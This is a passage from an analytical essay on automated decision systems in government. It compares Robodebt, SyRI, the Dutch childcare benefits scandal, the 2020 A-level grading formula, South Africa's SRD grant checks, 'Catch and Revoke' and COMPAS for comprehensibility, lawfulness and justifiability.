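| Level | People voting on a system | Visa applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. That the authority used AI | Did not need to ask, because the interviewer had told them | Rarely mentioned software |
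| 2. Who decided, and under what law | Who is responsible for introducing it? Is there a right of appeal? | The quoted refusal letter already cited the regulation |
| 3. The reasons in one's own case | How would it handle my case? | Why was 1,500 dollars not enough? |
| 4. How the system is built and performs | Why introduce it? Which facts does it use? What mistakes does it make? | Does a US visa speed things up? |
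| 5. How the model works inside | How much does each fact count? | No clear example in the quoted posts |

The voters asked mostly about level 4, including the questions about purpose that Pamuk wants governments to answer. Only 6 of their questions were about how a system would handle a particular case. The applicants asked mostly about level 3. The difference probably reflects the two groups' situations more than their character, since the interviewer had asked the voters to judge a whole system, while the applicants wanted a visa. Before an election, the tenant might ask why the council bought the software, and after a refusal, which bank transfers counted as income.

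Some people were interested in level 5. In *Better Together?*, participants said the facts the algorithm used and the weights it gave them were especially important. One social counsellor had supported the algorithm until the printed explanations showed that it favoured men over women and counted caring duties only against women. After hearing this, two others in the group also changed their votes. The AMS algorithm used a fairly simple formula, so its weights could fit on a sheet of paper. With a complex model, the counsellor would have had to rely on statistics about how it treated men and women.

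Some of what people wanted to know falls outside the scale. Applicants asked how long they would wait and whether to apply again, and the counsellors in the welfare fraud study prioritized procedure. A tenant could reach all five levels and still not know the appeal deadline or which document would prove that the transfers repaid a loan.

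## Public systems that failed, and what was wrong with each

Refused applicants can often only guess at an authority's reasons, but courts and official inquiries can make it disclose its files. Of the six failed systems described here, only the Dutch tax authority's is known to have learned its rules from data. Three others applied fixed rules or formulas written by people, and the governments behind the remaining two have not disclosed enough for outsiders to tell which kind they used. Fixed rules are usually easier to understand than a trained model, so if comprehensibility were enough for legitimacy, the three systems that used them should have done best.

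### Robodebt and its missing legal basis

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays them, it began as a pilot in early 2015. Software compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. The agency calculated benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office's figure often covered a whole year. If someone did not supply payslips, the software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for each one.

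To illustrate the effect, suppose a benefit pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150 that fortnight. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
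| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75 |
| Overpayment each fortnight | $0 | $500 − $75 = $425 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $425 = $5,525 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the scheme would have demanded 5,525 dollars. Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the practice for the official inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

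The method was easy to understand, since it only divided an annual total by 26, but it had no legal basis. Under Australian law, a debt depended on what a person was entitled to in a particular fortnight, which an annual total cannot establish. The legal magazine LSJ reports that government lawyers warned in November 2014, before the pilot, that the method conflicted with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* helps explain why the warning had so little effect. It found that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

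Each person who received a demand had to find the fault for themselves. The letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, which rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the agency kept using it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so one person's success did not help the next. In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato with the support of a legal aid body. That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

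The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 of them, so roughly 88 percent paid at least part of a debt that had no legal basis. Private debt collectors pursued many of them, and others may have assumed that the agency was right, so a high rate of payment is not evidence that an authority had the right to demand the money.

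The government refunded what it had collected, and a settlement approved in 2021 added 112 million dollars. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, then uncovered evidence of what officials and ministers had known. A second settlement in June 2026 will pay 475 million dollars to about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars. SBS News reports that some of the people the scheme pursued went without food or died by suicide.

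The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that authorities explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Either step would have exposed the averaging. The commission also recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any advice on whether the law needs changing, and that the tribunal publish important first-instance decisions on social security. These recommendations may matter more, because the first two would not have exposed the legal advice of 2014. The woman in the example needed to know how the agency had calculated the 5,525 dollars, and that it had no legal power to calculate it that way.

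### SyRI and the people who never knew

A Dutch court stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication) before anyone could show that it had harmed a particular person. The system let authorities combine up to 17 categories of personal data, including taxes, benefits, debts, housing and education. It searched the data for signs of benefit or tax fraud and produced reports on people whom investigators might want to examine. A law in force from 2014 authorised it, and the authorities used it in a handful of projects, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods.

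Nobody had to tell residents that SyRI had flagged them, so they could hardly bring complaints themselves. Instead, privacy organisations, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the legislation as a whole. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the law too opaque to strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion, partly because the government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators. The government said disclosure would help fraudsters adapt.

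The government said that SyRI used no self-learning methods, but the judges replied that they could not check this without seeing the model. Because the model was secret, even the court could not establish whether SyRI discriminated against residents of poor areas.

SyRI was thus unlawful because it was not comprehensible enough. The judges required the law to provide enough openness and safeguards for somebody to verify how the model worked, not for every resident to understand it. It remained unclear whether the system was justifiable, although *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had found no new cases of fraud. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. There was no list of people wrongly investigated, so there was nobody to compensate.

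### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch system for helping parents with childcare costs did enormous harm, though its software was only partly to blame. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the allowance, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Until 2018 the model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found that the officials received no information on why an application had scored highly.

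After selection, a family could face ruin. For example, if a parent received 10,000 euros in a year but could not prove they had paid the last 400 euros of their own share of the childcare bill, the tax authority reclaimed the full 10,000. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no clear answer, and some who requested their files received pages almost entirely blacked out.

Investigators also cut off whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, assuming that about 80 percent of them were frauds, and they needed no algorithm to do this. Officials used the model to help decide whom to examine, but a better model would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule or the group investigations.

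The scandal complicates the idea that a court can settle whether a practice is lawful. For years the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the tax authority's view that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it changed its position and allowed repayments in proportion to the mistake, although the text of the law had not changed. Until then, a parent with an excellent explanation of the rule would still have lost an appeal, because the courts were applying a rule with unjustifiable consequences. The tax authority's use of nationality is a simpler matter. The Dutch data protection authority found it unlawful and discriminatory in 2020, and later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data.

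A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that many parents at one childminding agency had lost their allowances at the same time. The national ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament then spent years extracting documents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least 30,000 euros.

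### A published formula for A-level grades

The British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at about 18, largely determine which university they can attend. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. It then adjusted the predictions with a statistical formula that did not use machine learning.

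For larger classes, the formula set the number of each grade using the school's results from the previous three years, then assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils. If 10 percent of a school's past mathematics pupils had earned an A, and this year's class of 20 had done about as well as its predecessors in earlier exams, the class would receive two A grades. A pupil ranked third would get a B at best, even if the teachers had predicted an A, because of earlier pupils' results. For very small classes, the formula used the teachers' predictions unchanged, which helped private schools, where small classes are more common.

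Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, 13 August. Few pupils are likely to have read it, but they did not need to, because news coverage conveyed the main idea in a sentence and each pupil could compare the grade with what the teachers expected. Ofqual's formula had lowered about 39 percent of the predicted grades in England. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government let everyone keep the teachers' prediction if it was higher.

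The system lasted four days in public, compared with more than four years for Robodebt. Openness let people see quickly what they were being asked to accept, but it did not make them accept it. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht predicted that making a whole process public might reduce its perceived legitimacy. It did here, but the pupils had good reason to object, so the loss of confidence was an argument for openness.

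The formula preserved the national average but treated individual pupils unjustifiably. The third-ranked pupil could do nothing to earn an A, and had no right to appeal against the teachers' ranking. Ofqual did have serious reasons for using the formula, since teachers tend to predict generously and it wanted grades to mean the same in 2020 as in other years. Its own analysis found no evidence that the formula had introduced bias between groups of pupils. The reversal raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 percent in 2019 to 38 percent, which was hard on applicants from other years.

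The government withdrew the grades before the pupils' legal challenges reached a hearing, so no court tested Pamuk's view that the formula was lawful.

### South Africa's automated income checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to adults with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020 and has required people to apply online since April 2022. Software applies fixed rules to each application. It compares the applicant with official databases on tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and checks with the applicant's bank whether more than 624 rand arrived that month. If the two checks conflict, the bank's figure prevails.

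The fault resembles the one that might have affected the tenant. Suppose a woman with no income receives 700 rand from a neighbour to buy the neighbour's medicine. The software counts the deposit as income and refuses her the grant. A person reading her bank statement could ask what the money was for, but the software has no such step. Until the case reached court, the rules also barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, so she could not have proved what the money was for.

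In January 2025 the Gauteng High Court held in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) that both checks were unconstitutional. A think tank and a campaign group brought the case, with statements from people the system had refused. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. The judge read "income" as money received regularly from work or investments. He found that the bank check, which the grant agency had called a blunt instrument in its own reports, could not distinguish income from other deposits and automatically treated them all as income. He saw nothing wrong with asking applicants to declare all the money they had received, including gifts, because anything that was not income could then be excluded.

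The government argued that a grant for millions of people invites fraud and that no other method could prove individual income as reliably as checking bank accounts. The Gauteng High Court accepted the risk of abuse but concluded that the government had kept faulty checks to save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify but budgeted for 10.5 million. Preventing fraud would be a good reason to check bank accounts, but if the judge was right, the problem was more than poor data, because the government knew the check was wrong and kept using it for another reason.

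The people wrongly refused are harder to count. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley links the fall to the new application process. But regulations introduced that April also cut the income limit from 595 rand to 350, so part of the fall came from a stricter rule rather than errors in applying it. A better guide is a 2021 estimate by university researchers that outdated data led to the rejection of 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The campaigners put this estimate before the court.

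On appeal, the campaigners also cited a 33 percent error rate in the databases and said that the agency had rejected 99 percent of appeals, according to Roberts (2026). If both figures are right, a real second look should have overturned far more than one refusal in a hundred, but an appeal that excludes new evidence mostly repeats the original check.

The High Court ordered the government to accept SRD grant applications in person and to raise the grant and its income limit over time. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that government lawyers warned the orders could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. The court had still not ruled on 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal ordinarily suspends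 such orders. About 8 million people receive the grant while the appeal is pending.

### "Catch and Revoke"

The American "Catch and Revoke" policy, under which AI searches foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorism, is the least comprehensible of the six. Pamuk notes reports of 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence. At first it cited the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, and later it mentioned only a criminal records check. It never explained how it used the AI tool, so nobody outside the government can say which students the tool selected or whether it relies on machine learning, a list of keywords or something else. The State Department said in August 2025 that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, most of them for overstaying or breaking the law and 200 to 300 for support for terrorism.

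Most of what is known about how students were selected comes from a lawsuit that the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association brought over the arrest and deportation of non-citizens who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. At the trial in Boston in July 2025, a senior immigration official testified that a team of analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. People had therefore done much of the searching, using a list whose makers are not accountable to anyone in government.

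In September 2025 the judge, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting people for lawful political speech. In January 2026 he issued an order protecting members of the two associations from retaliatory changes to their immigration status. His ruling concerned the officials' deportation policy and did not decide whether the State Department may use AI to screen posts. Three trade unions challenged the social media monitoring more directly in a suit they filed in New York in October 2025.

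Explaining the AI tool would not fix the fault that Young found. If officials may not punish a student for an opinion, a letter that accurately quotes the post that led to the punishment only makes the violation easier to prove. The student therefore has a reason to want the letter, and the government may have a reason not to send it.

### What a list of failures leaves out

Inquiries are held only after failures, so these cases cannot show how often AI-assisted decisions fail or whether opacity makes failure more likely. Suppose that 90 of 100 public systems are opaque, and that 10 percent of systems fail whether they are opaque or not. Nine of the ten failed systems would be opaque, and a reader who studied only those ten might wrongly conclude that opacity had caused the failures.

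Systems with fixed rules may also be prominent among known failures partly because their faults are easier to find and prove. A lawyer can prove that dividing by 26 gives the wrong answer, or that software counted a loan as income. A trained model that sends slightly too many seasonal workers to review breaks no rule that anyone can quote, and each worker sees only their own review, so the pattern is hard to notice.

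COMPAS, the secret risk score in *Loomis*, survived a legal challenge because the sentence had to rest on other grounds, which a higher court could test. The sentencing judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

Indiana's Supreme Court had taken a similar approach in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), which concerned the LSI-R, a 54-item questionnaire on matters such as criminal record, work and drug use. An assessor adds up the points, so a defendant can in principle check the total. The court cited research supporting the tool's reliability and did not require judges to understand the statistics behind it. Judges could use the score to help decide on probation and treatment, but not as an aggravating circumstance or to set the length of a sentence.

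In both American cases the score supplemented a decision that the judge had to justify in other ways. Under Robodebt the averaged income was the only ground for the debt, and in South Africa the bank deposit was the only ground for the refusal, so neither decision could be justified once its ground proved false. But a human decision-maker does not guarantee that a system will survive. Investigators had to follow up SyRI's reports before anyone faced a penalty, and the court in The Hague still struck down the law. It asked whether the law protected the privacy of everyone whose data the system might process, while the Wisconsin court asked whether one defendant had received a fair sentence. COMPAS might have fared worse under the Dutch test.

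A tool can also survive a legal challenge without being shown to be useful. *Loomis* established that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but the court did not find that doing so improves sentences.

The table compares the six failures and COMPAS on the three qualities. The lawfulness entries follow rulings by courts and regulators where there are any, and the other two columns are assessments based on the facts above.

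| System | Method | Comprehensible? | Lawful? | Justifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | In principle, but the letters did not explain it | No: averaging could not prove a debt | No: it invented debts for people with uneven earnings |
| SyRI | Undisclosed; the government said it was not self-learning | No: secret model, and no duty to notify people | No: too opaque to justify the intrusion on privacy | Unclear: legitimate aim, but little sign of results |
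| Dutch childcare benefits | Self-learning model, then review by officials | No: neither parents nor officials knew why the model chose a case | No as to nationality; courts accepted full repayment until 2019 | No: small mistakes led to ruinous debts |
| A-level grades | Fixed statistical formula | Largely: published, with a main idea that pupils could grasp | No court ruled | Not for individuals held back by their school's past results |
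| South African grant | Fixed rules | In principle, but applicants could not correct the data | No, according to the High Court; appeal pending | No: it counted loans and other people's money as income |
| "Catch and Revoke" | Undisclosed AI tool | No: students received no evidence | A court found the related deportation policy unconstitutional but did not rule on the tool | Not where it punishes lawful speech |
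| COMPAS in *Loomis* | Secret scoring formula | No, though the judge's other grounds were | Yes, within limits | Unproven |
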